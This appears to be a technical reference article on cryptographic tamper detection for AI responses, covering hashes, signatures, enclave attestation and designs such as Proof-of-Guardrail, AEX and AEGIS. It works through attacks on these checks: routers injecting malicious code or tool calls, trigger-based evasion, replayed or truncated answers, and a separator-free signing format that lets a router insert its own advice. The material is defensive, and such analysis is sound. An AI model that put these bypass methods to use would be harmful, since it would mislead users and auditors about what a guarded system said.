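# Detecting tampering with AI outputs by attestation, signatures and hashes

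## How a signed statement exposes a changed AI response

Tamper detection for AI outputs is a set of cryptographic methods for finding out whether someone has altered an AI system's answer or the program that produced it. Most people use AI over a network, on computers that belong to someone else, and receive the answer as ordinary text. They can't tell from the text which program wrote it or who edited it afterwards. One remedy is to send the answer with a short signed statement that identifies the program that ran and contains a fingerprint of the question and the answer. The verifier, which is either the user or, more often, software working for the user, compares the statement with what arrived.

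Suppose a person with $20,000 in savings asks a financial-advice bot on Telegram whether to put it all into a newly launched crypto token. The bot is an AI agent, in which a language model plans the steps, calls tools such as web search, and writes the replies. Its developer advertises that a guardrail, a program that checks or blocks an agent's inputs and outputs, fact-checks every answer. The bot advises against the purchase and suggests risking at most a few percent of the person's wealth. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) staged a conversation much like this one with a working bot in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*.

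The user sees the advice and the advertisement but nothing that connects them, so they have only the developer's word that the guardrail is switched on. Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents*, the project page for the same work, illustrates this problem with a similar finance bot. Jin and colleagues reject making the developer open the agent for inspection, because its system prompt (the standing instructions that shape its behaviour) is often the developer's main trade secret. They also reject hiring an auditor, because bots that work across many platforms have no auditor whom everybody trusts.

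### Who could change the answer

The developer has the most opportunities to tamper. Because the developer's own account delivers the message, the developer can skip the guardrail, run a weakened version of it, or rewrite an answer that has already passed it. The threat model of Jin and colleagues includes negligence as well as malice, and a guardrail misconfigured by accident looks the same from outside as one disabled on purpose.

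A router is a service that forwards requests for AI models to model providers. Agents use routers because one account gives access to many models, often at a lower price. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a router ends the client's encrypted session and opens a separate one to the provider, so the router's operator can read and rewrite the whole exchange in plain text. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free routers and found nine that injected malicious code into responses.

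*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 such services and found no confirmed injection in 3,332 screened responses, although four services returned tool calls that the request had expressly disabled. Differences in method may help explain why this result is milder than that of Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues bought from marketplaces such as Taobao and collected free routers from public communities, while Wu and colleagues required public prices, an English interface and payment by card or PayPal. Wu and colleagues also sent a fixed set of harmless, standalone requests, which would probably miss a router that waits for a particular trigger before injecting anything. Liu and colleagues found two routers that used triggers to evade detection. Neither study gives a rate for the whole market, but together they document tampering by routers as a risk that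 varies a good deal with where the customer buys the service.

Transport layer security (TLS), the encryption behind ordinary secure web connections, stops an outsider on the network from reading or altering traffic between two machines. It protects each connection separately, so any intermediary that decrypts the message can change it. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) adds some less obvious attacks, in which an attacker on the network path may cut a streamed answer short or attach an old or unrelated signed statement to a new answer.

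The last suspects are the two parties that control the machine. In the example, the developer rents a server and has administrator rights on it, while the cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS), owns the hardware and the software layer that divides it among customers. On an ordinary server, either could alter the guardrail's memory while it runs.

### Hashes and signatures

The simplest defence is to send a hash with the answer. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the function used in the Telegram demonstration, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. *Secure Hash Standard* (Dang, 2015), the US federal standard for these functions, gives their purpose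 as detecting whether a message has changed since its hash was computed. If somebody changes "a few percent" to "half" in the investment advice, a user who hashes the received text gets a string that doesn't match the original hash.

A hash alone protects against accidental changes and little else, because anyone who rewrites the response can also replace the old hash with a hash of the new version. The user needs a hash from someone whom the attacker cannot impersonate.

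A digital signature lets a reader check whether anyone has changed an AI response. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check one. *Digital Signatures*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists two assurances a signature provides: the claimed signatory signed the information, and nobody has modified it since. Someone who intercepts the response can still rewrite it and recompute the hash, but cannot produce a valid signature for the new version without the private key.

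The user must also know whose public key to use. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain party. The key that signed that certificate may need its own certificate, and the verifier follows this certificate chain up to a root certificate that it accepts without further proof, called the trust anchor. The whole chain depends on the verifier's earlier decision to trust that root, which checking the certificates cannot replace.

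### Who vouches, and which program ran

The developer could hash each question and answer, sign the hash, and send the signature to the user. The party whose key signs such a statement is its issuer. Guan's AEX is a worked-out protocol of this kind for existing AI services. It adds a signed object to the service's normal reply that binds a hash of the request the client sent to a hash of the output the client received. The hashes won't match if an unauthorised router makes an edit, or if pieces of a streamed answer are missing or out of order.

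However, an issuer signature doesn't protect users from the developer. A developer who has switched off the guardrail can sign the unguarded answer, and every check will succeed because the developer did issue it. Guan acknowledges that with a malicious issuer, the signature proves only that this issuer signed this request and output. AEX also doesn't establish which model weights ran or whether the service inserted a hidden prompt. An issuer signature therefore suits a user who trusts the company but worries about tampering in transit. It doesn't help the user with the savings question, who worries about what the company itself has changed.

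An attestation adds the identity of the code. It requires an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is an isolated part of a computer that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Hardware or a hypervisor, the software layer that separates virtual machines, protects the enclave. The Telegram demonstration uses AWS's Nitro Enclaves. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, each is a separate virtual machine without permanent storage, remote login or outside network access, and even an administrator of the host server cannot access the data or programs inside. This keeps out the developer, who administers that server, but not AWS, which runs the hypervisor.

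When the enclave loads a program, the platform computes a hash of the program image. This hash, called the measurement, changes if the developer changes a single line of the code. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists separate hashes for the whole image, the operating-system kernel with its startup files, and the application. Only a program inside the enclave can then request an attestation document. The hypervisor produces this document, which contains the measurements. AWS's infrastructure signs it with a key whose certificate chain leads to a root certificate that AWS publishes.

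The program can also include some bytes of its choice in the document. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* limits this field to 1,024 bytes, which is too few for a long answer. The program therefore includes a SHA-256 hash of the request and the response, which takes 32 bytes however long the answer is. A hash included in signed data for this purpose is called a commitment. Once AWS has signed it, anyone can detect a substituted answer because it won't match the hash.

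Sources use the word "attestation" differently. In the narrower sense, it is a platform's signed statement about the code in an enclave. Guan uses it for the signed object in AEX, which doesn't require an enclave, and *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, from the US research organisation RAND, extends it to assurances about a model's performance or fairness. Enclave attestation combines well with signing requests and responses, because a program inside the enclave can be the issuer that signs them. The user then learns both who vouches for the request and response and what code held the signing key.

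*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a general architecture for remote attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. It defines trustworthiness as a quality of the other system and trust as a choice someone makes about it. An attestation document supplies information about trustworthiness. In the savings example, the user decides whether to trust the system and also acts as the verifier, though the architecture allows a separate service to do the checking and report the result.

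### The Proof-of-Guardrail design

Jin and colleagues needed to let the user identify the guardrail exactly while letting the developer keep the agent secret. They therefore divided the software into a public part, which the platform measures, and an unmeasured private part.

The public part is a wrapper program *f*. It contains the guardrail *g* and its configuration, and it sits between the agent and everything else. In the demonstration, *f* is a complete enclave image containing a small Linux system, the supporting software, and a startup script that isolates the network, starts the guardrail and launches the agent. The agent *A* is private. The developer loads it after the platform has taken the measurement, and *f* treats it as a secret input.

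The platform takes the measurement *m* before the agent *A* is loaded, so anyone can build *f* from its published source and compute the *m* that an honest deployment should have. If *m* also covered *A*, it would depend on the developer's secret prompt, and no outsider could compute it. But because *m* doesn't cover *A*, a developer can replace a careful financial adviser with a reckless one without changing the measurement.

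For the savings question the sequence runs as follows. The user's message *x* enters *f*, which hands it to the agent. The agent's only route to a language model is a small proxy server inside *f*, and this proxy intercepts the inputs, the tool calls and the outputs and applies the guardrail to them. What emerges is the response *r*, or in the paper's notation

*r* = *g*(*x*, *A*).

The program *f* then computes the commitment

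*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*)

and requests an attestation document, σ, from the platform. The document carries both *m* and *d* under AWS's signature, and *f* returns *r* and σ together. The design permits Hash(*r*) alone where the link to the question is unimportant, and the Telegram demonstration used that shorter form.

The user now holds *x*, *r* and σ, has the source code of *f*, and knows AWS's root certificate. Verification consists of three comparisons, and the user can make them offline, without the developer's cooperation:

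- The signature on σ must be valid, and its certificate chain must end at the AWS root.
- The measurement in σ must equal the one that the verifier expects for the published *f*.
- The hash of the *x* and *r* that the user holds must equal the commitment in σ.

### Which check catches which change

| Change | Who could make it | Check that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the guardrail before loading it | Developer | Measurement |
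| Altering the document, for instance to insert the expected measurement | Developer, or anyone on the path | Signature |
| Writing a false document and signing it with a homemade key | Developer, or anyone on the path | Signature (the chain does not reach the AWS root) |
| Rewriting the answer after it leaves the enclave | Developer, or anyone on the path | Commitment |
| Rewriting the question before it reaches the enclave | Developer, or anyone on the path | Commitment, if it covers *x* |

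Jin and colleagues simulated an edited guardrail, a corrupted document and a rewritten answer, and verification correctly failed each time. The developer appears in every row of the table. An AWS enclave has no network connection of its own and communicates only through its host server, which the developer controls. The developer cannot reach inside the enclave but can intercept its output, so a correct measurement of the enclave would offer little protection without a commitment to the response.

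Each of the three checks is of little use without the other two. AWS signs whatever bytes a program in an enclave submits, without checking what they mean. A developer could write a ten-line program that accepts any text and requests an attestation document over its hash, run it in a real enclave, and get a genuine AWS signature on an answer that no guardrail ever saw. The signature and commitment checks would both pass. Only the measurement would reveal the deception, because it would be the measurement of the ten-line program. The commitment shows what went in and what came out only because the verifier can read in the source of *f* that *f* computes it from the real request and the real response. If the verifier skips the measurement, the other two checks show only that somebody with access to an AWS enclave once hashed this text.

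A developer can also run the agent outside any enclave and send no document. No check fails in that case, because there is no document to check. Users can defend against this by treating any answer without a valid document as unverified.

A signed statement cannot expose tampering by every party. AWS is one exception, because Jin and colleagues explicitly assume that its hypervisor measures the code correctly and protects the signing keys. They argue that the developer already relies on AWS, so the user doesn't have to trust an additional organisation. That is reasonable, though the developer chose AWS, and the user may have had no dealings with it before. Anyone with physical access to the hardware is another exception. The RAND page repeats a vendor's description of enclaves as tamper-proof against physical access, which is a stronger claim than the research supports. Xie and colleagues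 note that physical and microarchitectural side channels (signals such as timing or power use that reveal what a chip is doing) can leak an enclave's contents, and they exclude such attacks from their security claims.

The commitment exposes the router's edits if the router sits between the user and the attested program. In the savings example, the router would more naturally sit between the agent and an outside model provider, where it could alter the model's words before *f* hashed them. The commitment would then cover the altered words and would not expose the change.

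If the platform measures and signs honestly, the three checks support only the conclusion that **a program with measurement *m* ran in a genuine enclave and submitted the hash of exactly this request *x* and this response *r* for signature**.

To conclude that "the guardrail checked this advice", a verifier must also read *f* and confirm that every answer passes through *g*. *ClawGuard*, Sahara AI's announcement of the software, says the assurance that the response came from an agent under the declared guardrail assumes that nobody can execute arbitrary commands inside the enclave. An agent that could do so might bypass the guardrail while the measurement stayed correct. Even if the guardrail did run, its verdict on the token may still have been wrong.

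## Choosing what to hash and sign in a request and response

Whoever writes the program *f* decides which data go into the commitment. A poor choice can let an altered or misplaced answer pass all three checks, even when AWS measures and signs honestly. Part of the difficulty is how to turn a question and an answer into one string of bytes, which the notation Hash(*x*, *r*) doesn't specify.

### Binding an answer to its question

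The design by Jin and colleagues permits a hash of the response alone. Suppose the finance bot uses this shorter form, and its developer wants users to buy the new token. The developer first asks the bot whether 2% of one's savings is a sensible amount to put into an index fund. The bot replies, "Yes, that is a sensible amount to invest." The guardrail approves the reply, and AWS signs a document containing its hash. The developer stores the reply and the document, then sends both when the user later asks about putting all $20,000 into the token. The signature is valid, the measurement is correct, and the hash of the received text matches the commitment, even though the bot gave that reply to a different question.

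Signing Hash(*x*, *r*), where *x* is the question and *r* is the reply, lets users detect a reply to a different question. The user hashes their own question together with the reply and gets a value that doesn't match the one AWS signed. Hashing only the reply would work if it repeated the whole question, as in "You should not put all $20,000 into this token", but few chat replies do.

How much of the conversation *x* includes also matters, because a follow-up such as "What about half?" means nothing without the earlier messages. Programs that call a model directly usually send the entire conversation with every request, so a hash of the request covers the history. A Telegram bot stores the history itself, so if *f* hashes only the latest message, the developer can change the earlier turns that the model sees and the commitment will still match. Hash(*x*, *r*) also doesn't stop the developer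 from reusing an old answer to an identically worded question. Preventing that requires a nonce, a fresh random value from the verifier.

### Joining the parts without ambiguity

Joining a request and a response end to end before hashing them loses the boundary between the two, so different pairs can have the same hash. For example, the request "Pay 10" with the response "0 euros approved" and the request "Pay 100" with the response " euros approved" both become "Pay 100 euros approved". The encoding causes this collision, so a stronger hash function would not prevent it.

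According to EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*, the company's EigenAI service signs a blockchain network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output, joined with no separators. It joins the messages within the prompt the same way, so "Hello" and "World" become "HelloWorld".

A router could exploit this without forging a signature. Suppose the user asks, "Should I put all my savings into this token?" The router adds " Yes, put in everything." to the end of the question and forwards it to the model. EigenAI signs the joined string, which contains the question, the router's sentence and the model's reply, in that order. The router then sends the user an answer made up of its own sentence followed by the model's reply. When the user joins the original question to this answer, the result is the same string that EigenAI signed, so the signature verifies even though the model never wrote "Yes,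 put in everything."

The format, as EigenLabs documents it, allows this attack. A valid signature therefore proves the prompt and output authentic, as the page states, only if nobody rewrote the request on its way to the service.

Designers often combine several remedies. One is to write the length of each part in front of it. The first payment example then becomes 6, "Pay 10", 16, "0 euros approved", and the second becomes 7, "Pay 100", 15, " euros approved", which are different strings. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, uses this method to tie a signing key to an enclave on Intel hardware. It puts a four-byte length before each variable-length field, and the remaining fields have a fixed width.

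Another remedy is to hash the request and the response separately and sign the two hashes together. The company Phala runs an AI router inside an enclave, and its *Signature* describes an older Phala format that does this. The signed text is the request hash, a colon and the response hash. Every SHA-256 hash has the same length, so the text can be divided in only one way. Separate hashes also let the user show an auditor the response and prove it genuine while keeping the request private, at least if the request is hard to guess.

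A domain tag is a fixed label placed in front of data before hashing, so that hashes made for different purposes differ even when the data is the same. Without domain tags, a request and a response containing the same text have the same hash, and an attacker might present a signed hash of one as a hash of the other. Guan's AEX, the signing protocol for existing AI services described earlier, uses AEX-REQ-V1 for requests, AEX-RESP-V1 for complete responses, and other labels for stream chunks and signatures.

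### Raw bytes or canonical JSON

AI services mostly exchange requests and responses as JSON, a text format made of named fields. Programs can write the same JSON data differently. They may put the model's name first or last, add spaces between fields, or write 1.0 instead of 1. Any of these differences changes the hash of the raw bytes.

The alternative is to hash a canonical form. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS) prescribes one order for the fields, one way to write each number and no optional spaces, so equivalent objects produce identical bytes. Guan chose JCS for AEX because requests often pass through gateways that decode the JSON and write it out again. Rewriting the JSON would change a hash of the raw bytes without altering anything the model sees. The JCS hash stays the same, but it changes if the gateway adds a field, alters a value, or inserts even one space in the text of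 a message.

Canonical hashing needs some care with malformed input. If an object contains two fields called "model" with different values, one program may read the first and another the second. AEX therefore assumes that field names are unique and doesn't provide a valid attestation for objects it cannot put into a single canonical form.

Existing designs differ on this point:

- Phala hashes the exact bytes of the request and response. For a streamed answer this includes the framing, the small pieces of text that separate one event from the next.
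- *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), another Internet-Draft, specifies a hash of the canonicalised request body.
- In the March 2026 version of AIR, Tsyrulnikov called for hashes of the raw bytes and defined no canonical form. The July version leaves each program to define its own payload, so a verifier has to find out from the program's source or documentation what it hashes.

Raw bytes are simpler to hash and sign than canonical JSON, and two programs are less likely to compute different hashes from the same input. Raw bytes suit client software that records exactly what it sends and receives. Canonical JSON seems the better choice where harmless reformatting in transit is likely.

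EigenAI signs only the network number, the model's name and the "content" fields of the request and response, which is riskier than either. The signature doesn't cover the role of each message, which distinguishes the developer's standing instructions from the user's words. It also doesn't cover tool calls, because the common chat format puts them in a separate field. A router could therefore insert a malicious tool call into an EigenAI response without invalidating the signature. AEX hashes the whole response object, including tool calls.

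### How AEX binds a request

An AEX client and the issuer each compute a request commitment, the client from the request it sent and the issuer from the request that arrived. If the two values differ, something changed on the way. Gateways often add harmless fields, such as an identifier for tracing errors, so Guan lets the client choose among three binding modes:

- **full** covers the entire request;
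- **top_level_exclude** covers everything except a list of named top-level fields;
- **top_level_include** covers only a list of named top-level fields.

The last mode also records which of the listed fields were absent. Suppose the client lists the model, messages and tools, but sends a request without a "tools" field. The client's commitment includes a note that "tools" was missing. If a router adds the field, the issuer leaves out the note and computes a different hash. Without this rule, a router could go undetected when it added a field that the client wanted to protect but had no reason to send.

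The table applies the three modes to a request that contains a model name, messages and a temperature setting.

| Change on the way | full | top_level_exclude (trace identifier) | top_level_include (model, messages, tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway adds a trace identifier | Mismatch | Match | Match |
| Router edits a message | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Router adds tools | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch |
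| Router changes the temperature | Mismatch | Mismatch | Match |

The bottom right-hand cell shows the price of the most permissive mode. Any field the client forgot to list is open to change.

Let *R* be the request without its own "attestation" field, *B* the binding mode with its list of fields, and *N* an optional nonce from the client. AEX gathers the selected fields, the note of absent fields, *B* and *N* into one object. With ‖ for joining strings of bytes, the commitment is

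request_commit = SHA-256(AEX-REQ-V1 ‖ JCS(BoundRequestInput(*R*, *B*, *N*))).

Including *B* lets the client detect a router that weakens the mode. A router might replace "full" with a list containing only the model's name and then edit the messages freely. The issuer's commitment would then contain the weaker mode, so it wouldn't match the one the client computes with the mode it originally chose.

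For an ordinary response object *O*, again without its "attestation" field, the commitment is

output_commit = SHA-256(AEX-RESP-V1 ‖ JCS(*O*)).

This second hash doesn't involve the request at all. The issuer ties the two together by signing one object that contains both.

A client can also mark attestation as required, and the service should then return an error if it cannot supply one. But the request commitment doesn't cover that instruction, and a router could delete it, so the client still has to reject an unsigned response itself.

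### Recording permitted changes

Some changes to requests and responses are legitimate. For example, a bank's gateway might add a compliance instruction to each employee's request and remove account numbers from each answer. With plain commitments, both edits would look like tampering. AEX handles each edit with a signed record that links the hash before the edit to the hash after it.

The employee's software computes the request's original commitment, *q*₀. The gateway adds the instruction, computes the commitment *q*₁ of the new request, and signs a record of the change from *q*₀ to *q*₁. The model provider runs the new request and includes *q*₁ in its attestation as the effective request commitment. If there are several gateways, their records must form an unbroken chain from the original commitment to the effective one. Every step must use the same binding mode and nonce, so that no gateway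 can loosen the binding the client chose.

Answers work similarly. The provider signs the commitment of its original output, and the gateway signs a record linking that commitment to the one for the redacted version. The employee's software never sees the original. It checks that the signatures are valid, the records connect, and the last hash matches the text it received. Each record also includes whether the output was a stream or a single object, because AEX hashes the two differently and a gateway may convert one into the other.

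These records establish who made a change and give the stated reason for it as a short policy label. They don't limit what the change can be. Guan states that AEX doesn't show that an accepted edit is correct, reasonable or minimal. A trusted gateway could change "a few percent" to "half" and sign a valid record of the change. The records are useful for assigning responsibility, but the client should accept them only from parties it would trust to edit the answer.

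### Hashing a stream

Many services send an answer in small chunks as the model writes it. Signing each chunk separately would show that every chunk is genuine, but an attacker could still drop or reorder chunks. AEX uses a hash chain, in which each step depends on all the previous ones.

Let C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ be the chunks in order of arrival. The hash of chunk C in position *i* is

H(*i*, C) = SHA-256(AEX-CHUNK-V1 ‖ *i* ‖ JCS(C)),

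where *i* takes up eight bytes. The chain starts from the request. If *q* is the request commitment and *e* is the effective request commitment (equal to *q* if nobody rewrote the request), then

chain₀ = SHA-256(AEX-STREAM-V1 ‖ *q* ‖ *e*),

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(*i*, Cᵢ)).

The output commitment is the final value, chainₙ. The issuer signs it and attaches the signed attestation to the last chunk.

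Suppose the finance bot's answer arrives as C₁ = "Do not ", C₂ = "buy the token, " and C₃ = "hold cash." The issuer signs chain₃ and a chunk count of three. An attacker on the path tries to change the advice. Except where the table notes otherwise, the attacker keeps the signed attestation on whichever chunk comes last.

| Attack | Text the user sees | What the client computes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
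| Delete C₁ | "buy the token, hold cash." | chain₀, then H(1, C₂), then H(2, C₃) | Two steps, and the final value is not chain₃ |
| Swap C₂ and C₃ | "Do not hold cash.buy the token, " | chain₀, then H(1, C₁), H(2, C₃), H(3, C₂) | Three steps, but the final value is not chain₃ |
| Cut off C₃ together with the attestation | "Do not buy the token, " | chain₂ | Nothing signed to compare it with, so the client reports a cut-off stream |
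| Cut off C₃ and move the attestation to C₂ | "Do not buy the token, " | chain₂ | chain₂ is not chain₃ |

Because the chain begins with the request commitment, an attacker also cannot attach the whole stream to another question.

Because the signature comes at the end of the chain, a person may have read most of the answer, and an agent may have acted on it, before the signature arrives. AEX partly solves this with checkpoints, which are signed statements partway through the stream. In the example, a checkpoint attached to C₂ would cover chain₂ and a count of two. If the connection then failed, the client would know that the first two chunks were genuine and that the rest was missing.

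Checkpoints work only for a stream that nobody has rewritten. If a gateway merges two chunks into one, the chain changes even though the text doesn't, so the gateway needs a signed record of the edit. That record covers only complete outputs. AEX forbids combining it with checkpoints because the start of the provider's stream may not match the start of the gateway's version. Phala's *Receipts and sessions* describes a simpler method, in which one hash covers the full response body and there is no proof for partial responses. The client fetches the signed record after the stream ends.

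### One document per answer or one key for many

Jin and colleagues request a fresh attestation document for each user input. In their tests, requesting the document took 97.8 milliseconds on average, and verifying it took another 5.1. Generating a reply inside the enclave took 2.4 to 2.8 seconds, so the document added about 4%. This delay is tolerable for a chatbot but would be noticeable in a service that handles many short requests.

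Alternatively, the enclave can attest a key once. When the enclave starts, the program inside generates a key pair and puts the public key into the attestation document, in the space that would otherwise hold the commitment. The private key stays in the enclave, where the program uses it to sign a receipt for every exchange. A verifier checks the attestation document once, then checks only the signature on each receipt. Guan's prototype, which used this kind of signature with a simulated model on a single machine, verified a non-streamed response in a median of 0.495 milliseconds.

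Phala's *Receipt* specifies a format in which each receipt contains an identifier, the time, the name of the model the client requested, a log of events, the identifier of the signing key and a signature. The receipt also contains a hash of the enclave's set of public keys, which must match the one in the attestation. According to Phala's *Attestation report*, the attestation covers that key set together with a nonce from the user, and the key set has an expiry date.

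To check a Phala receipt, the verifier removes the signature field, converts the rest to canonical JSON (JCS) and verifies the signature with the attested key. It then hashes the raw bytes of its own copies of the request and response and compares the results with the two hashes in the log, which cover the request as the router received it and the response as the router returned it.

The log can also hold hashes of the request the router forwarded and the response it received from the model provider. If the received and forwarded requests have different hashes, the user can see that the router changed the request but cannot tell from the hashes what it changed. AEX's signed records serve a similar purpose, but each party signs its own edit, whereas Phala's router alone keeps and signs the entire log.

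In the AIR format, a receipt includes hashes of the request, the response, the model files and the attestation document. Tsyrulnikov requires that the signing key be used only to sign receipts. If the same key also signed login tokens or encrypted connections, an attacker might get the enclave to sign bytes for one of those purposes and then present them as a receipt.

A receipt and a fresh attestation document support slightly different conclusions. A receipt shows that a key belonging to an attested program signed these hashes. As Tsyrulnikov points out, the attestation usually dates from when the program started, so it doesn't show that the exchange took place at that time. A fresh document contains both the platform's signature and the commitment, but its measurement still describes the image as it was loaded, so it doesn't show the current state of the running program.

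The greater difference between the two methods is the risk of key theft. Someone who copies the signing key out of an enclave can produce valid receipts on any computer until the key expires or verifiers stop accepting it. With a fresh attestation document for each answer, the program holds no such key to steal, so an attacker would have to keep control of a program inside the enclave. For a service with heavy traffic, the attested key is probably still worth the added risk if the key set expires reasonably soon.

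In either arrangement, the verifier has to recompute the hashes and compare them with the signed ones. OpenGradient's *Verify Attestation*, a web page for checking signed responses from the company's enclaves, marks this comparison as optional. A user who skips it learns that an enclave signed a pair of hashes, but not that they belong to the text on the screen.

### Guessing a prompt from its hash

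Although nobody can reverse SHA-256, an attacker who finds a hash in a log can recover a predictable input by hashing guesses until one matches. Suppose an app builds each question from a form, always in the words "Should I put [amount] into [token]?" With 200 possible amounts and 1,000 tokens, there are 200,000 possible questions, and an attacker can hash them all on a laptop in under a second. In the March draft of AIR, Tsyrulnikov gives yes/no questions as an example of inputs that an attacker could recover this way. Short answers can be recovered in the same way.

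A random nonce inside the hashed data makes guessing impractical, because the attacker would have to guess the nonce too. It also prevents an observer from noticing that two people asked the same thing. AEX includes the client's nonce in the request commitment for these reasons, though it doesn't require one.

The protection lasts only while the attacker doesn't know the nonce. The issuer repeats the nonce in the AEX attestation, so anyone who obtains the whole attestation can add it to each guess and test the guesses as before. A log that stores commitments without their nonces is much safer than one that stores complete attestations.

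A nonce doesn't hide the request if it is in the receipt but not in the request hash. AIR has an optional nonce field, but its request hash is a plain hash of the payload, so an attacker can test guesses against it. Phala's request hashes are also plain, but Phala releases a receipt only to a client that presents the same access key as the original request. This helps until that client shares the receipt. A single combined Hash(*x*, *r*) gives some protection if the answer is long and private, but none against someone who already has the answer.

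### What the commitment leaves out

A hash of the request and the response covers what passed between the client and the program, which leaves out much of what shapes an answer.

- **Hidden prompts.** A service can add its own instructions after it hashes the user's request. In the design by Jin and colleagues this is deliberate, to keep the agent private. Documents that the agent looks up and results that its tools return also fall outside Hash(*x*, *r*). Tsyrulnikov proposes separate hashes for each of these in a future version of AIR, but the verifier could check them only against copies that it already had.
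- **Sampling settings.** These include the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. If the client specifies a temperature, a hash of the full request covers the value it asked for, but not the value the service used. A receipt could state the latter. The verifier could then reject an unwanted setting, but generally couldn't confirm it by running the model again, because large models on specialised chips don't give bit-for-bit identical results each time.
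- **Model weights.** These are the numbers that a model learns in training. The model name in a Phala receipt is only the one the client requested. AIR does require a hash of the model files. Even so, two services with the same file hash may run numerically different models, for example if one of them stores the weights at lower precision in memory to save space.

Trusting the model hash in AIR also requires trusting the program that reports it. A program could hash one set of files and run another, and the receipt's signature would still be valid. To rule this out, the verifier has to know which program held the signing key and read that program's code to check that it runs the same files it hashes.

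## Establishing which program the measurement should name

On AWS Nitro Enclaves, a measurement is a string of 96 hexadecimal characters, and nobody can tell from the string what the program does. The verifier can only compare it with an expected value. If the finance bot's developer posts that value on the bot's website, a match shows that the enclave runs the image the developer intended, which may not contain a guardrail.

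To rule out an image without the guardrail, somebody has to trace the expected measurement back to source code and read that code. Xie and colleagues call their procedure for this "audit, reproduce, pin, attest." They wrote it for AEGIS, a router whose message-handling code runs inside a Nitro enclave, but it would work equally well for a guardrail.

### From source code to a pinned value

For each release, the AEGIS operator takes the source code *s* and a fixed build recipe *R* and computes the measurement

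*m* = Build(*s*, *R*).

The operator signs a manifest containing *s*, *R* and *m*, then adds it to a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone quietly change or delete old ones. The client does the following before it sends any data:

1. Obtain the manifest and the source, and check the operator's signature.
2. Read the source and decide whether it does what the operator claims.
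3. Rebuild the image from *s* and *R*, and compare the resulting measurement with *m*.
4. Check that the log contains the manifest, and that it still contains everything it held when the client last looked.
5. Store *m* as the only measurement to accept, which is known as pinning.

After that, each new connection needs only a comparison between the pinned value and the one in the enclave's attestation document.

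Xie and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that the client's data nevertheless reaches an enclave running some other image. In words, it is

Pr(wrong image) ≤ Pr(forged attestation) + Pr(hash collision) + Pr(forged manifest signature).

With sound hardware and standard cryptography, every term on the right is negligible. The proof assumes that the same source always builds to the same image and that AWS signs documents only for images it has loaded. The review in step 2 is the only check that the source is harmless, which the proof neither assumes nor shows.

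### Reading the code

A review is realistic only if there is little code to read. AEGIS puts only the relay in the enclave and leaves logins, billing and the choice of provider account on the ordinary server. The relay has 851 lines in five files, and the build fails if the relay includes code from the rest of the router. Xie and colleagues also applied a broader count to AEGIS and the nearest comparable system, OpenGradient's open-source gateway, and found 1,236 lines in AEGIS and 10,434 in the gateway. OpenGradient's enclave also selects providers and handles payments.

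The reviewer of AEGIS checks that the relay passes on every request and response byte for byte, sends them only to destinations fixed in the image, and reveals nothing to the server beyond such things as message length and timing.

Xie and colleagues tested whether software could do this review by planting ten separate rule violations in the code and giving it to two coding agents. OpenAI's Codex found eight. It missed a mismatch between a destination's host name and its path, and a case where the server controlled the model name in the request. Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten, and neither agent flagged the clean version.

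This was a small trial on a minimal test version, with faults that the system's own designers devised. A developer would presumably hide a real backdoor more carefully. Xie and colleagues call the result calibration evidence, and it does suggest that a user could have a coding agent do a first review of a small program.

Besides the 851 lines, the enclave image includes a networking toolkit and a base system. AEGIS fixes their versions but leaves their review to the wider community. The finance bot's program *f* contains a complete small Linux system as well as the guardrail. Jin and colleagues expect most casual users to rely on the community's judgment of a guardrail instead of evaluating the code themselves, which means trusting the reviewers as well as AWS.

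### Rebuilding the image

A review of the source is useful only if the image came from that source. In a reproducible build, the same source and recipe give identical bytes on any computer. Ordinary builds often produce different bytes for innocent reasons, such as a tool that writes the current time into a file. A single different byte changes the measurement, and the measurement alone doesn't show whether the difference comes from a timestamp or a backdoor.

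AWS's own build tool shows how hard it can be to establish which program a measurement should name. The tool combines the developer's program with a precompiled Linux kernel, startup program and driver. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, compares the precompiled files for version 1.2.2 of the tool with files built from AWS's published source. None of the three hashes matched. A different configuration probably explains the kernel mismatch, but Trail of Bits left the other two unexplained.

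Two people who both use AWS's precompiled files may still get the same measurement, and so "reproduce" an image that neither can fully trace to source code. This adds a modest risk for the finance bot, because its users already trust AWS to measure the image. The risk matters more when the builder is under suspicion.

Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries, in enclaves that Meta itself isn't supposed to be able to read. Meta hired Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch, and the firm described the lessons in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (April 2026). Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Five of the eight concern what the measurement covers or how anyone could know its correct value. The other three concern firmware patch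 levels, permitted processors and the freshness of attestations. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones open.

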